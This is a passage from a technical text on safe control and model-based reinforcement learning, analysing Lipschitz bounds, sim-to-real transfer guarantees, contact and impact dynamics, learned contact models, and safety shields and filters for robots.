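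Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 brings the limit to within 0.0001 of the true one. But $\gamma K_P$ is then 1.089, and the value falls from 0.5 to 0 over a distance of about 0.00002. In this example, the function approximates the set closely only when it is extremely steep. An engineer who uses the discounted value as a certificate would need to check separately that the policy stays in the set.

Li and colleagues (2024) avoid the error in the set by discounting differently, in problems where the system has to reach a goal without becoming unsafe on the way. Let $r(s)$ be the signed distance to the goal's boundary, positive inside the goal, and $\ell(s)$ the signed distance to the unsafe region as before. Such a value function satisfies

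$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max\big\{r(s),\ \gamma\max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}\Big\}.$$

The value multiplies each future clearance by a power of $\gamma$, which is positive and so never changes the clearance's sign. For every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the value is therefore positive exactly when some policy reaches the inside of the goal while staying outside the unsafe region. If $\gamma K_P\le1$, the value's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, because discounting cancels the growth at each step and taking minima and maxima does not increase the constant.

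This value function also gives a transfer bound. Let $B$ be the largest gap between its values in the model and in reality, and let the model's one-step error be at most $\Delta$. The next values then differ by at most $B+\Delta$, so $B\le\gamma(B+\Delta)$ and

$$B\le\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\Delta=0.01$, the bound is 0.09, so the real system can reach the goal safely from any state with a model value above 0.09.

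The limitation is that states far from the goal have very small values. If every point of the goal is within 0.5 of its boundary, a state that needs $t$ steps has a value of at most $0.5\times0.9^t$. This is above 0.09 for 16 steps but not for 17. For a goal 50 steps away, the model error would have to be below about 0.0003, and a neural network that approximates the value function would need similar accuracy.

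This kind of discounting doesn't work when the system must stay safe forever. The discounted clearances of a safe trajectory shrink towards 0, so their minimum over all time is 0 for every safe state, which leaves no margin for model error. An engineer therefore needs a goal region where a known controller can keep the system safe from then on.

### Distances that keep labels apart

We can also change the distance instead of smoothing the indicator. If we add 1 to the ordinary distance between two states whenever exactly one of them is unsafe, the failure indicator has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Duality then gives $|P(F)-\bar P(F)|\le W'$ without a ramp or margin, where $W'$ is the Wasserstein distance under the new distance.

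The jump is now in the dynamics. Two carts 0.001 apart make the same move, and only one of them reaches the wall. They are now 1.001 apart, about a thousand times the original distance. Starting the carts closer together makes the ratio of new to original distance as large as we like, so $K_P$ is infinite and the sum $1+K+K^2+\dots$ no longer bounds the error of a rollout.

The transition loss also changes. If the model predicts 0.995 and the real cart reaches the wall at 1, the error is now 1.005 instead of 0.005. The loss can be small only if the model almost always predicts the label correctly, which is what matters for safety. Label-preserving encoders apply the same idea to latent states.

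Recorded transitions provide a direct estimate of the error from wrong labels. Suppose a deterministic model predicts the correct label in all of 30,000 independent recorded transitions. With 95 per cent confidence, its error rate on that kind of data is then below 0.0001 per step. If the prediction restarts from the real state at each of 100 steps, wrong labels add at most 0.01 to the error in the predicted failure probability. This bound applies only to the policy and conditions under which the data were recorded, since a policy that moves closer to the wall produces different data.

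In some systems, states with different labels are already separated. As and colleagues construct an example with three states at positions 0, 1 and 2, where only state 1 has a cost. Under the policy chosen in simulation, the probability of moving from state 0 to state 1 is 0.51 in the simulators and 0.52 in the real system. With $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted cost is 50.49 in simulation and 51.48 in reality.

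$K_V$ is 100 here, since states 1 and 2 are 1 apart and have costs of 100 and 0. The model is wrong only at the starting state, which has a discounted weight of 0.01, so the average Wasserstein error is 0.0001. The theorem adds $99\times100\times0.0001=0.99$ to the simulated cost, which equals the gap between the real and simulated costs. The Lipschitz assumption, which fails for a joint limit, holds here because no two states with different costs are close together.

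A bisimulation metric also places states far apart when their futures differ. Delgrange and colleagues use a version for a fixed policy that compares discounted properties, such as the discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state. Two carts at almost the same position can be far apart in this metric if one is about to hit the wall and the other is not, even though neither is unsafe yet. The distance therefore jumps where failure becomes unavoidable under that policy.

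## Contact, impact and friction

A robot's distance from a wall changes smoothly as it approaches, but its velocity changes almost instantly when it touches. Before contact, nearby states have nearby successors. At contact they may not, because the robot has already collided in one state but not in the other. Legged robots and robot hands work through contact, so this affects many of the systems that engineers want to certify.

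### A bouncing ball

A ball lands at 2 m/s and rebounds at 0.8 of that speed, 1.6 m/s. A second ball, falling 1 mm above it at the same speed, lands half a millisecond later. In between, the first ball is moving up and the second down, so their velocities differ by 3.6 m/s.

Halving the gap between the balls shortens the interval to a quarter of a millisecond, but the velocities still differ by 3.6 m/s during it. The ratio of velocity difference to height difference rises from 3,600 to 7,200 per second, and it grows without limit as the gap shrinks. If a controller reads the state every 5 ms, the ratio also grows without limit around any starting height from which the ball touches the floor exactly at a reading, so $K_P$ is infinite.

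The positions are better behaved. The gap between the balls closes at 3.6 m/s for half a millisecond, going from 1 mm to −0.8 mm, so the balls are never more than 1 mm apart during the impact.

### Springy contact

No real floor is perfectly rigid. Suppose that the ball presses into the floor as into a spring of stiffness $k$, and let $m$ be its mass. While they touch, the ball's velocity follows a cosine, $v\cos(\omega t)$, where $v$ is the landing speed and

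$$\omega=\sqrt{k/m}.$$

Two balls falling at speed $v$, a distance $d$ apart, land $d/v$ seconds apart. During contact, each ball's velocity follows a cosine of amplitude $v$ and angular frequency $\omega$, which changes by at most $v\omega$ per second. The velocities therefore differ by at most $v\omega\times d/v=\omega d$, so the map from position to velocity has a finite Lipschitz constant, $\omega$. For a mass of 1 kg and a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, $\omega$ is 100 per second, and two balls 1 mm apart differ in velocity by at most 0.1 m/s instead of 3.6 m/s.

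However, this floor is so soft that the ball sinks 2 cm into it and stays in contact for 31 ms. Reducing the depth to 2 mm requires a hundred times the stiffness, which raises the Lipschitz constant to 1,000 per second.

Measuring velocity in other units lowers the Lipschitz constant of the contact but raises that of the flight. If a velocity difference of 1 m/s counts as 0.01, the spring contact has constant 1. But a flight of 0.1 seconds turns that velocity difference into a position difference of 0.1 m, so the flight has a constant of about 10.

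### Grazing impacts

A collision can also happen at an arbitrarily low speed. Suppose someone throws a ball upwards under a ceiling, and without the ceiling it would rise to a distance $\delta$ above the ceiling's height. The ball hits the ceiling at speed $\sqrt{2g\delta}$, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s², and the impact changes its velocity by $1.8\sqrt{2g\delta}$. A ball thrown at the same speed from a point $\delta$ lower just reaches the ceiling and falls back without an impact.

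| Difference in starting height $\delta$ | Difference in velocity afterwards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.25 m/s | 250 per second |
| 0.1 mm | 0.080 m/s | 800 per second |
| 0.01 mm | 0.025 m/s | 2,500 per second |

The velocity difference shrinks to 0 as $\sqrt{\delta}$, so the outcome is Hölder continuous with exponent one half but not Lipschitz.

### Simultaneous impacts

The velocity difference between the two bouncing balls ends once both have bounced, but a difference can last when several contacts happen at the same time. Suppose a 2 kg ball rests on a frictionless line, a 1 kg ball approaches it from each side at 1 m/s, and no collision loses energy.

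If the left-hand ball arrives first, the middle ball moves right, hits the right-hand ball, bounces back and hits the left-hand ball again. After these three collisions, the middle ball moves left at 0.37 m/s. If the right-hand ball arrives first, the middle ball ends up moving right at 0.37 m/s. As the gap between the two arrivals shrinks towards zero, so does the duration of the whole sequence, but the middle ball's final velocity still differs by 0.74 m/s between the two cases.

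The same difficulty arises when a box lands flat or when a foot's heel and toe strike together. With springy contacts, the collisions overlap and the outcome varies continuously with the margin, but very steeply if the springs are stiff.

### Sticking and sliding

A block on a floor stays still until a push exceeds the maximum static friction. Once it slides, friction is usually weaker. A 1 kg block with a friction coefficient of 0.5 at rest and 0.4 in motion doesn't move under a push of 4.90 N, but under 4.91 N it accelerates at about 1 m/s² and travels 0.49 m in the first second. The next state is therefore discontinuous in the action, so $K_P^a$, the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the action, is infinite.

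Many models use a single coefficient for static and sliding friction. This removes the jump in acceleration when a block starts to slide, because a push just above the threshold produces only a tiny acceleration. Sliding friction can also bring states together. Two blocks that slide at 1.0 and 1.1 m/s slow down at the same rate, so their velocities stay 0.1 m/s apart until the slower one stops, and then converge. The friction force still switches direction at zero velocity. With a coefficient of 0.4, a network that predicts the force on a 1 kg block has to fit a jump of 7.8 N, but a network that predicts the block's next velocity does not.

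### The least error of a smooth model at a jump

Suppose the real next state jumps by $J$ at some point. A continuous model makes almost the same prediction just before and just after that point, so it errs by at least $J/2$ on one side.

The average error can be smaller. Let the model have slope at most $K$, and let the real next state be constant on either side of the jump. At a distance $x$ on each side, the real next states are $J$ apart and the model's predictions at most $2Kx$ apart, so the two errors add up to at least $J-2Kx$. Summing over all $x$ up to $J/(2K)$, where this expression reaches 0, gives

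$$\int_0^{J/(2K)}(J-2Kx)\,dx=\frac{J^2}{4K}.$$

If the data are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, this is the smallest possible average error. A straight ramp of slope $K$ centred on the jump attains it.

For $J=0.5$ and $K=1$ the average transition loss $L_P$ is at least 0.0625. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $K_R=1$, the model's value function has a constant of at most 20, and the DeepMDP bound is

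$$\frac{0.95\times20\times0.0625}{0.05}\approx 24.$$

Values are at most 20 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is useless. A steeper model with $K=10$ has a smaller loss, 0.00625, but $\gamma K$ is then 9.5, so the formula gives no finite $K_V$.

A flatter model with $K=0.53$ has a higher loss, 0.12, but it lowers $K_V$ to 2 and the bound to 4.5. This works only because the real next state does not depend on the current one except through the jump. When an object coasts, nearby states stay the same distance apart, so the real slope is 1 on both sides of the jump. If the jump goes in the same direction as the slope, a model with $K=1$ can't make up any of it. The model's average error is then at least $J/2=0.25$ for a jump in the middle of the interval, and the bound is 95.

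### Early experiments with learned contact

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups tested how well neural networks learn contact. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) simulated a 10 cm cube that falls, tumbles and comes to rest, varying only the contact stiffness. They used MuJoCo, a physics simulator that treats contacts as damped springs. For each stiffness, they generated 10,000 training trajectories with small measurement errors and tuned the networks separately. They then compared the networks with an exact copy of the simulator that started from the same imprecise measurements.

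| Setting | Stiffness per unit of mass | Its square root (per second) | Deepest penetration | Squared one-step error of the exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2,500 | 50 | 12 mm | 0.084 |
| Medium | 300 | 17 | 26 mm | 0.011 |
| Soft | 100 | 10 | 40 mm | 0.0032 |

Even the exact simulator predicts worse when contact is stiff, because its starting state is slightly wrong. The square root of its error is 5.1 times as large in the hard setting as in the soft one, while the spring formula gives a factor of 5. For the medium setting, the measured factor is 1.9 and the formula gives 1.7.

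Networks trained on 5,000 trajectories in the hard setting predicted 50 steps ahead less accurately than networks trained on 50 trajectories in the soft setting. Increasing the data from 50 to 5,000 trajectories reduced the gap between test and training error more than a hundredfold in the soft and medium settings, but less than tenfold in the hard one. The best weight decay found by tuning was zero for the hard setting and small for the others. Weight decay favours smooth functions by keeping weights small, so this result agrees with the least-error calculation.

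The hard setting is close to MuJoCo's default, yet the cube sinks into the floor by 12 per cent of its width. Parmar and colleagues conclude that common simulated benchmarks may be much easier than real hardware. A Lipschitz constant measured in such a simulator is smaller than the real one, which weakens any guarantee that relies on it.

For *ContactNets*, Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020) had already tossed a real object, a 10 cm acrylic cube, onto a wooden surface. They tracked it with cameras at 148 frames per second and kept 570 tosses. Each impact lasted less than one frame. If we model the contact as an undamped spring, it lasts $\pi/\omega$ seconds, so $\omega$ must have been above about 460 per second, compared with 50 in the hard simulation.

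Their method learns the signed distance between each corner of the cube and the ground, and a similar function for friction, instead of learning the next state directly. A physics solver then computes the contact forces. The signed distance is smooth, although the resulting motion jumps. In training, the method searches for contact forces that explain each recorded transition and penalises forces that act at a distance, forces that leave the cube inside the ground, and friction in the wrong direction.

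With 32 training tosses, this method was at least as accurate in position as an ordinary network trained on 256, and more accurate in rotation. The ordinary network predicted that the cube would sink into the ground by over 20 per cent of its width on average, and more data hardly reduced this error. The simplest version of the new method reduced it to just under 2 per cent. However, the method relies on strict assumptions that objects are rigid, impacts do not rebound, and the motion between contacts is known exactly.

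In *Learning Contact Dynamics using Physically Structured Neural Networks*, Hochlehnert, Sæmundsson and colleagues (2021) built the rebound law into the network. One part of the network learns the forces between impacts, and another predicts whether an object is touching something. If it is, a formula reverses the object's velocity. They tested this in simulation on a ball that bounces without losing energy and a Newton's cradle with two balls.

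| Model | Error, bouncing ball | Error, Newton's cradle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary network with contact signal | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Network with rebound law | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The result depended on a simulated touch sensor, which labelled every contact in the training data. Without those labels, the structured network did no better on the bouncing ball than an ordinary one, because it fitted measurement noise as contacts and real contacts as smooth forces. The average error of 1.9 has a standard error of 1.0, so the advantage on that system is clear but its size is uncertain.

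### Implicit models and what they guarantee

ContactNets is an implicit model: it describes the next state as the solution of a small optimisation problem instead of as the output of a network. Bianchini, Halm and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Bounded Implicit Learning of Nearly Discontinuous Functions*, analysed why this helps, using a point mass that falls onto the ground and stays there. The only unknown is the ground's height $\theta$. If $z$ and $v$ are the mass's height and velocity and $\Delta t$ is the time step, the next velocity is

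$$v'=\max\Big\{v-g\,\Delta t,\ \frac{\theta-z}{\Delta t}\Big\}.$$

The second expression is the velocity that takes the mass exactly to the ground by the end of the step. Its slope in $\theta$ is $1/\Delta t$, or 200 per second for a 5 ms step, and its slope in $z$ has the same size. Halving the time step doubles both slopes.

The Lipschitz constant in $\theta$ appears in the learning-theory bound on the difference between a model's error on training data and on new data. This bound grows in proportion to $1/\Delta t$ for the usual loss, which compares predicted and observed velocities, but not for a loss like that of ContactNets, which lets the contact force violate the physical rules with a penalty. At a time step of 5 ms, the usual loss needs over a hundred times more data to reach the same bound. These are upper bounds, not measured errors, though they agree with the pattern in the cube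 experiment.

Bianchini and colleagues prove that their loss controls the graph distance, the distance from a recorded input-output pair to the nearest pair that the model could produce. This is a sensible measure when sensors are imprecise, since a steep model may fit a transition perfectly if we shift the recorded height by a millimetre. But the value bounds need a stronger kind of accuracy, because they use the transition loss $L_P$, which takes the input as given. They also show that, for a model with constant $L$, the prediction error is at most $\sqrt{1+L^2}$ times the graph distance. With $L=200$, a graph distance of 0.001 allows a prediction error of 0.2. So even though the loss avoids the problems that stiffness causes in training, stiffness can still weaken the transferred guarantee.

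### Contact models since 2022

The early experiments led to a common claim that networks need special parts to learn contact. Allen, Guevara and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics*. A graph network treats a scene as a set of points and passes information between them. Without any assumption about contact, their networks predicted real cube tosses more accurately than engineered robotics simulators, even after training on only 8 to 16 trajectories. This is consistent with the least-error calculation, because a continuous network can be accurate on average if it is steep enough at the jump. But the value bounds become looser as the network gets steeper, so good predictions of this kind do not by themselves yield a useful bound.

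In *Prismatic World Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined four small networks, called experts, using a gate that weights their outputs according to the current state and action. The gate is meant to recognise, for example, whether a foot is on the ground. The researchers trained humanoids in a simulator with soft contact and tested them, without further training, in one with stiff contact.

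| Dynamics model | Return with soft contact | Return with stiff contact | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 297 | 155 | 12% |
| Experts, ordinary version | 402 | 242 | 24% |
| Experts, version of Li and colleagues | 438 | 386 | 88% |

The single network lost 48 per cent of its return and the new model lost 12 per cent. Real contact is stiffer than most simulated contact, so this result is relevant to transfer from simulation to reality, though both environments in the test were simulated.

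Li and colleagues also describe their model as a stable combination of Lipschitz experts. But the weights on the experts change with the state, which can make the mixture steeper than its experts, as with the mixture of Gaussians in *Deep SPI*. If two experts' predictions are $J$ apart and the gate switches between them over a distance $b$, the model's slope there is about $J/b$. A sharp gate fits the jump well but gives the model a large Lipschitz constant, while a gradual gate has the same error as any other ramp.

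Several models from 2026 compute what physics determines and learn only the rest. *TACTIC* (2026) plans movements in which a robot's whole arm may touch objects. It computes the arm's motion from exact geometry and uses a learned model to predict how contacts form and break. *WorldContact* (2026) takes the robot's motion as given and predicts only the objects that the robot touches. In *DynaMimic* (2026), a network predicts contact forces and a rigid-body calculation turns them into motion. The network needs the commanded action as input as well as the pose, because a wrist in the same pose near the floor may be hovering or bearing weight. If the predicted force has Lipschitz constant $L_F$ in position, the next velocity of a single mass has a constant of at most $L_F\Delta t/m$, so a stiff force law still produces a model with a large constant.

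Prediction has improved, but errors at contact are still large by the standards of a certificate. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports lower trajectory errors than earlier neural models, in simulation and with real objects, when the network receives explicit contact information. *CW-WAM* (2026), a model for force-dependent tasks, has an error of 2.79 N when the contact force is changing, more than half the paper's 5 N threshold for contact. *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) generates most of its training data in a simulator fitted to a few real recordings, and its main stated limitation is that it depends on the accuracy of that fit. These papers measure average errors, and a value bound would also need a Lipschitz constant.

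### Separate modes and impact maps

A hybrid model represents contact explicitly, using modes (in the air, sticking, sliding) that each have their own smooth dynamics, surfaces in the state space where the mode switches, and an impact map that gives the state after a switch. The model can reproduce a jump exactly, and its Lipschitz constants describe only the motion within each mode.

To follow a small difference between two trajectories through an impact, we need more than the impact map, because the trajectories reach the surface at different times. The saltation matrix accounts for both. Let a ball land at speed $u$ and keep a fraction $r$ of it, and let a second ball be higher by $\Delta z$ and faster upwards by $\Delta v$. Once both have bounced, the differences are

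$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta z'\\ \Delta v'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-r&0\\ (1+r)\,g/u&-r\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\Delta z\\ \Delta v\end{pmatrix}.$$

The lower left entry comes from gravity. The higher ball lands $\Delta z/u$ seconds later, so gravity adds $g\Delta z/u$ to its speed before impact, and it keeps a fraction $r$ of that after the bounce. Meanwhile, the other ball is already rising and has lost $g\Delta z/u$.

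For $u=2$, $r=0.8$ and a gap of 1 mm, the balls are 0.8 mm apart after the impact, in the opposite order, and their velocities differ by 0.009 m/s. When the first ball lands again a third of a second later, they are 2.1 mm apart. A factor of about 2 per bounce therefore replaces the infinite Lipschitz constant. A model that places the floor 1 mm too low has errors of similar size.

This guarantee requires the real system and the model to make the same impacts in the same order, so every surface that the model narrowly misses must be further away than the accumulated error. Impact speeds must also stay away from zero, because the entry $(1+r)g/u$ grows from 8.8 per second at 2 m/s to 177 per second at 0.1 m/s. The ball eventually violates this condition because each bounce is slower than the last, and after 1.6 seconds it has made infinitely many bounces and come to rest. The product of the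 saltation matrices stops being informative well before then, even though both balls end up at rest on the same floor.

The number of modes, which grows with the number of contacts, is a further obstacle. If each of a cube's eight corners can be free, sticking or sliding, there are up to 6,561 combinations for one object, although geometry excludes many of them. Pfrommer and colleagues cite this growth as a reason not to learn a separate model for each mode.

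### Softened contact and noise

An engineer can instead use a model with soft contact and accept its error. Suppose the real ball rebounds from a rigid floor and the model has the spring with $\omega=100$ per second. If the ball touches the floor at the start of a 5 ms step, the real ball is moving upwards at 1.6 m/s when the step ends, while the model's ball is still sinking at about 1.75 m/s. The transition loss for that state is 3.4 m/s, almost the full jump in velocity at impact.

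A stiffer model is wrong in fewer states but has a larger Lipschitz constant $K$. In the ramp calculation, the least average loss is $J^2/(4K)$, so softening the contact lowers $K$ but raises this loss by the same factor, and their product stays at $J^2/4$.

Random disturbances before the impact make the real system's Lipschitz constant finite, for the same reason that noise smooths value functions. If the ball's height has a standard deviation of 1 mm, they add about 1,400 per second to the constant, which is the peak of the noise density times the jump of 3.6 m/s. If the standard deviation is 1 cm, they add about 140 per second. The guarantee then holds for a system that really has this much variation, which may be true of a legged robot on uneven ground but probably isn't true of a robot arm in a factory.

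### How often the system is near an impact

The average version of the value bound needs only a small average loss. A model that has the right modes but switches between them in slightly the wrong place makes large errors only when the real state lies between the true and modeled switching surfaces, which happens rarely if the surfaces are close together.

Suppose the model's switching surface is off by at most $\eta$, and the probability of being within $\eta$ of the real surface at a random step is at most $p\,\eta$ for some number $p$. The switching error then adds at most $J\,p\,\eta$ to the average transition loss.

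For example, a hopping machine lands at 2 m/s and leaves at 1.6 m/s once every 100 time steps of 5 ms. It moves 1 cm in the step in which it lands, so if the model's floor is 1 mm too low, the model fails to predict the landing in that step one time in ten. The average loss over all steps is $3.6/(10\times100)=0.0036$ m/s, although the largest loss is 3.6 m/s. Halving the error in the floor height halves the average loss, as it would in a smooth system.

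Like any average loss, $p$ depends on the policy that produced the data. Resting contact produces no jump. A standing robot is always at the switching surface, but its feet have no speed towards the floor.

### Distances that allow small timing differences

The bouncing balls are far apart only because the ordinary distance compares them at the same instant. Half a millisecond later they agree closely. We can account for this by treating the states just before and just after an impact as the same point. The distance between a ball about to land and one that has just bounced is then the falling ball's distance from the floor plus the rising ball's distance from the state in which it left the floor.

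Under this distance, two balls that start 1 mm apart stay within 1 mm of each other during the impact, so the jump disappears. A model that places the floor 1 mm too low has an error of at most about 1.8 mm, instead of 3.6 m/s on the steps where it fails to predict the landing.

Many value functions remain Lipschitz under this distance. Suppose the reward accumulates continuously in time and depends on velocity with $K_R=1$. With a gap of 1 mm, the balls bounce half a millisecond apart. Their rewards differ by up to 3.6 per second during that time, so the total difference is at most 0.0018, and it shrinks in proportion to the gap. Rewards that depend only on position cause no difficulty. If the controller collects its reward only at readings 5 ms apart, a landing that shifts past a reading changes the whole reward for that reading, and the value function again jumps by that amount.

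The guarantee no longer covers statements about velocity at an exact moment, such as "the gripper is not moving down at time 2.000 s", because the distance treats the two velocities at the floor as equal. Requirements about clearance can still transfer, as can velocity requirements that allow a few milliseconds either way.

The square-root dependence at grazing impacts remains under this distance, because a ball that just misses the ceiling has no impact to match. The jump at simultaneous impacts also remains. The 2 kg ball moves permanently left or right depending on which neighbour reaches it first, and allowing for differences in timing does not bring those two outcomes closer.

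## Shields: sudden overrides and the closed-loop constant

A shield introduces a jump in the policy, rather than in the dynamics as contact does. The jump occurs even when the dynamics and the original policy are smooth, because the shield replaces the proposed action on one side of a boundary and leaves it unchanged on the other.

Suppose the cart's policy moves it 0.1 towards the wall at position 1 at every step, and a shield reverses the move whenever the cart's position is above 0.8. The real cart is at 0.795 and the model's cart is at 0.805. One step later they are at 0.895 and 0.705, so both are clear of the wall, but the error has grown from 0.01 to 0.19. The closer together they start on opposite sides of 0.8, the closer the error after one step is to 0.2, so the closed-loop constant is infinite. This happens even though $K_P=1$ and the unshielded policy has $K_\pi=0$, because it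 always proposes the same displacement.

From then on, the real cart alternates between 0.795 and 0.895, and the model's between 0.805 and 0.705. If the reward is the position and $\gamma=0.99$, the value is about 85 at position 0.8 and about 75 just above it. Replacing the Lipschitz assumption with Hölder continuity doesn't save the transfer bound here, because the value function is discontinuous. It also jumps at 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and so on, because a cart starting at any of these positions eventually lands exactly on 0.8. The jump at 0.1 is still 9.3.

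Noise smooths the jump at 0.8 only if it acts before the shield chooses a direction, as noise in the position sensor does. If the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the probability of an override rises gradually around 0.8, and the closed-loop constant is about 9. The condition $\gamma K<1$ would then require $\gamma$ below 0.11.

### Guarantees for every allowed action

The cart's safety doesn't depend on the policy's Lipschitz constant, because the proof makes no assumptions about the policy. Let $\Delta$ be the model's largest one-step error and let $S$ be a set of safe states. Suppose the shield allows only actions whose predicted next state is inside $S$ and at least $\Delta$ from its boundary, and suppose every state in $S$ has at least one such action. If the cart is in $S$, its real next state is within $\Delta$ of the prediction, so it is also in $S$, and the argument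 repeats. Errors don't accumulate, because each prediction starts from the real state.

For the cart with $\Delta=0.01$, $S$ can be all positions up to 0.91. From 0.8 or below, the cart reaches at most 0.91. If it is between 0.8 and 0.91, the shield sends it back to 0.82 or less.

The constant $K_P$ matters if the shield measures the state inaccurately. The real and measured states then undergo the same action, so a measurement error of $e$ becomes at most $K_P e$ after one step, and the margin has to be $\Delta+K_P e$. With $e=0.01$, the cart's limit moves from 0.91 to 0.92. The override does not change $K_P$, which is the constant for a fixed action.

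A prediction about a particular policy, such as its reward, energy use or time to reach a goal, requires analyzing the closed loop because it depends on the actions that the shield and the policy actually choose. The safety proof above holds whether the cart's value is 85 or 75, so it cannot be used to determine the value.

### Jumps that push trajectories together or apart

An infinite closed-loop constant can overstate the damage. The reversing shield pushes carts on both sides of 0.8 towards 0.8. Two carts at distance $d$ on the same side stay $d$ apart, and two on opposite sides end up $|d-0.2|$ apart, which is at most the larger of $d$ and 0.2. With a model error of at most $\Delta$ per step, the distance after $n$ steps is therefore at most

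$$\delta_n\le 0.2+n\Delta .$$

Without the shield, the bound would be $n\Delta$. The shield adds 0.2 to it once, no matter how many times it intervenes. If the controller acts ten times as often and moves the cart 0.01 per step, the shield adds 0.02.

In continuous time, the corresponding condition is one-sided Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast nearby trajectories separate but not how fast they approach each other. In *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (2023), Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés mention a version that ensures unique trajectories even when the controller is discontinuous. They know of no result that establishes it for controllers that solve an optimisation problem at each state.

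Other overrides push trajectories apart, as the best policy does for the robot between two charging stations. If a shield steers robots round a pillar on whichever side is nearer, two robots that start a millimetre apart can pass it on opposite sides, and acting more often doesn't bring them closer.

### When the set of allowed actions changes

The proof that the optimal value function $V^*$ is Lipschitz compares two states and requires the same actions to be available in both, which a shield can violate. Grover and colleagues give a weaker sufficient condition. For two states at distance $d$, every action allowed in one must be within $K_A d$ of an action allowed in the other, where $K_A$ is a fixed constant.

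Repeating the earlier proof with the nearby action gives

$$K_V\le\frac{K_R+K_A K_R^a}{1-\gamma\,(K_P+K_A K_P^a)},$$

provided that the denominator is positive. This is the bound for a smooth policy with $K_A$ in place of $K_\pi$.

Two shields for the cart show the difference. Both allow displacements of up to 0.1 in either direction, and the reward is the position. One shield also forbids moving the cart past position 0.9, so the limit on forward displacement falls gradually from 0.1 at position 0.8 to 0 at 0.9, and $K_A=1$. For starting positions from 0 to 0.9 and $\gamma=0.99$, the best value has a Lipschitz constant below 9. The formula gives no bound because $\gamma(K_P+K_A K_P^a)$ is 1.98, which exceeds 1, so it is as loose here as for feedback controllers.

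The other shield forbids all forward motion above 0.8. A cart at 0.8 can move to 0.9 and stay there, for a value of 89.9. A cart just above 0.8 has to back up slightly first, which takes one step and lowers its value by 0.1. If that cart can't move backwards, it is stuck there with a value of about 80. The size of the jump in value therefore depends on how easily the system can get back to where the blocked action is allowed.

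Grover and colleagues' algorithm can handle a value function that jumps along known boundaries by extending the bounds at a sampled state only to states on the same side. A shield's boundaries are known, but the value function can also jump at any state from which the shielded system lands exactly on one of them. For the reversing cart, the list of boundaries has to include 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and all the other positions that lead to 0.8.

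Another of their examples has smooth dynamics but a discontinuous safety value. The state lies between −2 and 2, the policy picks a number $a$ between −1 and 1, and the next state is uniformly distributed between $a-1$ and $a+1$. The state must stay between −1 and 1 forever. From any state in that interval, always choosing $a=0$ achieves this with probability 1, so the safety value, which is the highest achievable probability of staying in the interval, is 1 inside it and 0 outside.

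This example also shows that, in random systems, limiting the risk of each allowed action may not keep the system safe over many steps. Suppose a shield allows any action from which the best achievable probability of staying inside the interval is at least 0.95. It then allows $a=0.1$, which leaves the interval with probability 0.05. A policy that chooses 0.1 at every step has a probability of only 0.006 of still being inside after 100 steps. Keeping that probability above 0.95 requires a per-step threshold of about 0.9995.

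### Grids, automata and the bouncing ball

An engineer can compute a shield by dividing the states into cells and allowing an action in a cell only if it is safe from every state in that cell. The allowed actions can then change at every cell boundary, so the shielded policy may have thousands of jumps instead of one.

If the actions are continuous, these jumps can be small. Suppose a shield keeps the cart from passing 0.9, using a grid with cells of width $w$, and the policy moves the cart 0.1 forward or as far as the shield allows. The shield must be safe for a cart at the far end of the cell, so it allows up to $w$ less displacement than would be safe from the cart's actual position. The next positions of two carts at distance $d$ differ by at most $d+w$. The grid therefore has the same effect as an additional model error of $w$ per step. With $\Delta=0.01$ and $w=0.001$, the error bound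 after 50 steps rises from 0.5 to 0.55.

If the cart can only move 0.1 forward or 0.1 back, the jump is 0.2 for any cell width. A finer grid only places the boundary more precisely, and it takes more computation.

Grid shields can handle the physical jumps of hybrid systems without a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a cell contains balls that fall at 2 m/s from heights between 0 and 20 mm, and the shield decides every 5 ms. If we ignore gravity during the step, balls from the lower half land, rebound at 1.6 m/s, and end the step rising, at heights between 0 and 8 mm. Balls from the upper half end it still falling, at heights between 0 and 10 mm. The shield is correct if it allows an action only when both groups of outcomes are safe. If the model's floor may be 1 mm too high or too low, the engineer widens the cell by 1 mm at each end before working out the outcomes. The proof depends on a complete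 list of possible next cells, which exists even though $K_P$ is infinite.

Some requirements depend on the past, such as "after entering the dusty area, recharge before doing anything else". A shield for such a requirement uses an automaton, a small memory that records which stage the system has reached. Suppose the model's robot cuts a corner 1 mm inside the dusty area and the real robot passes 1 mm outside it. The shield sends the model's robot to the charging station and lets the real one carry on. Both robots satisfy the requirement, but they may end up at opposite ends of the building. Unlike the cart's two directions, the two memory states stay different even if the robots meet again, so one small error can separate their actions for a long time.

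### Filters that solve an optimisation problem

Engineers who control motors or vehicles often use a shield that changes the command as little as possible. It is usually called a safety filter. Let $x$ be the state, $u$ the command and $\dot x=F(x,u)$ the rate of change of the state. A function $h$ is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter solves

$$\min_u\;|u-k(x)|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot F(x,u)+\alpha\,h(x)\ge 0,$$

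where $k(x)$ is the proposed command and $\alpha$ a positive number. The constraint allows the margin $h$ to shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. If some command satisfies the constraint at every state in the safe set, $h$ is a control barrier function.

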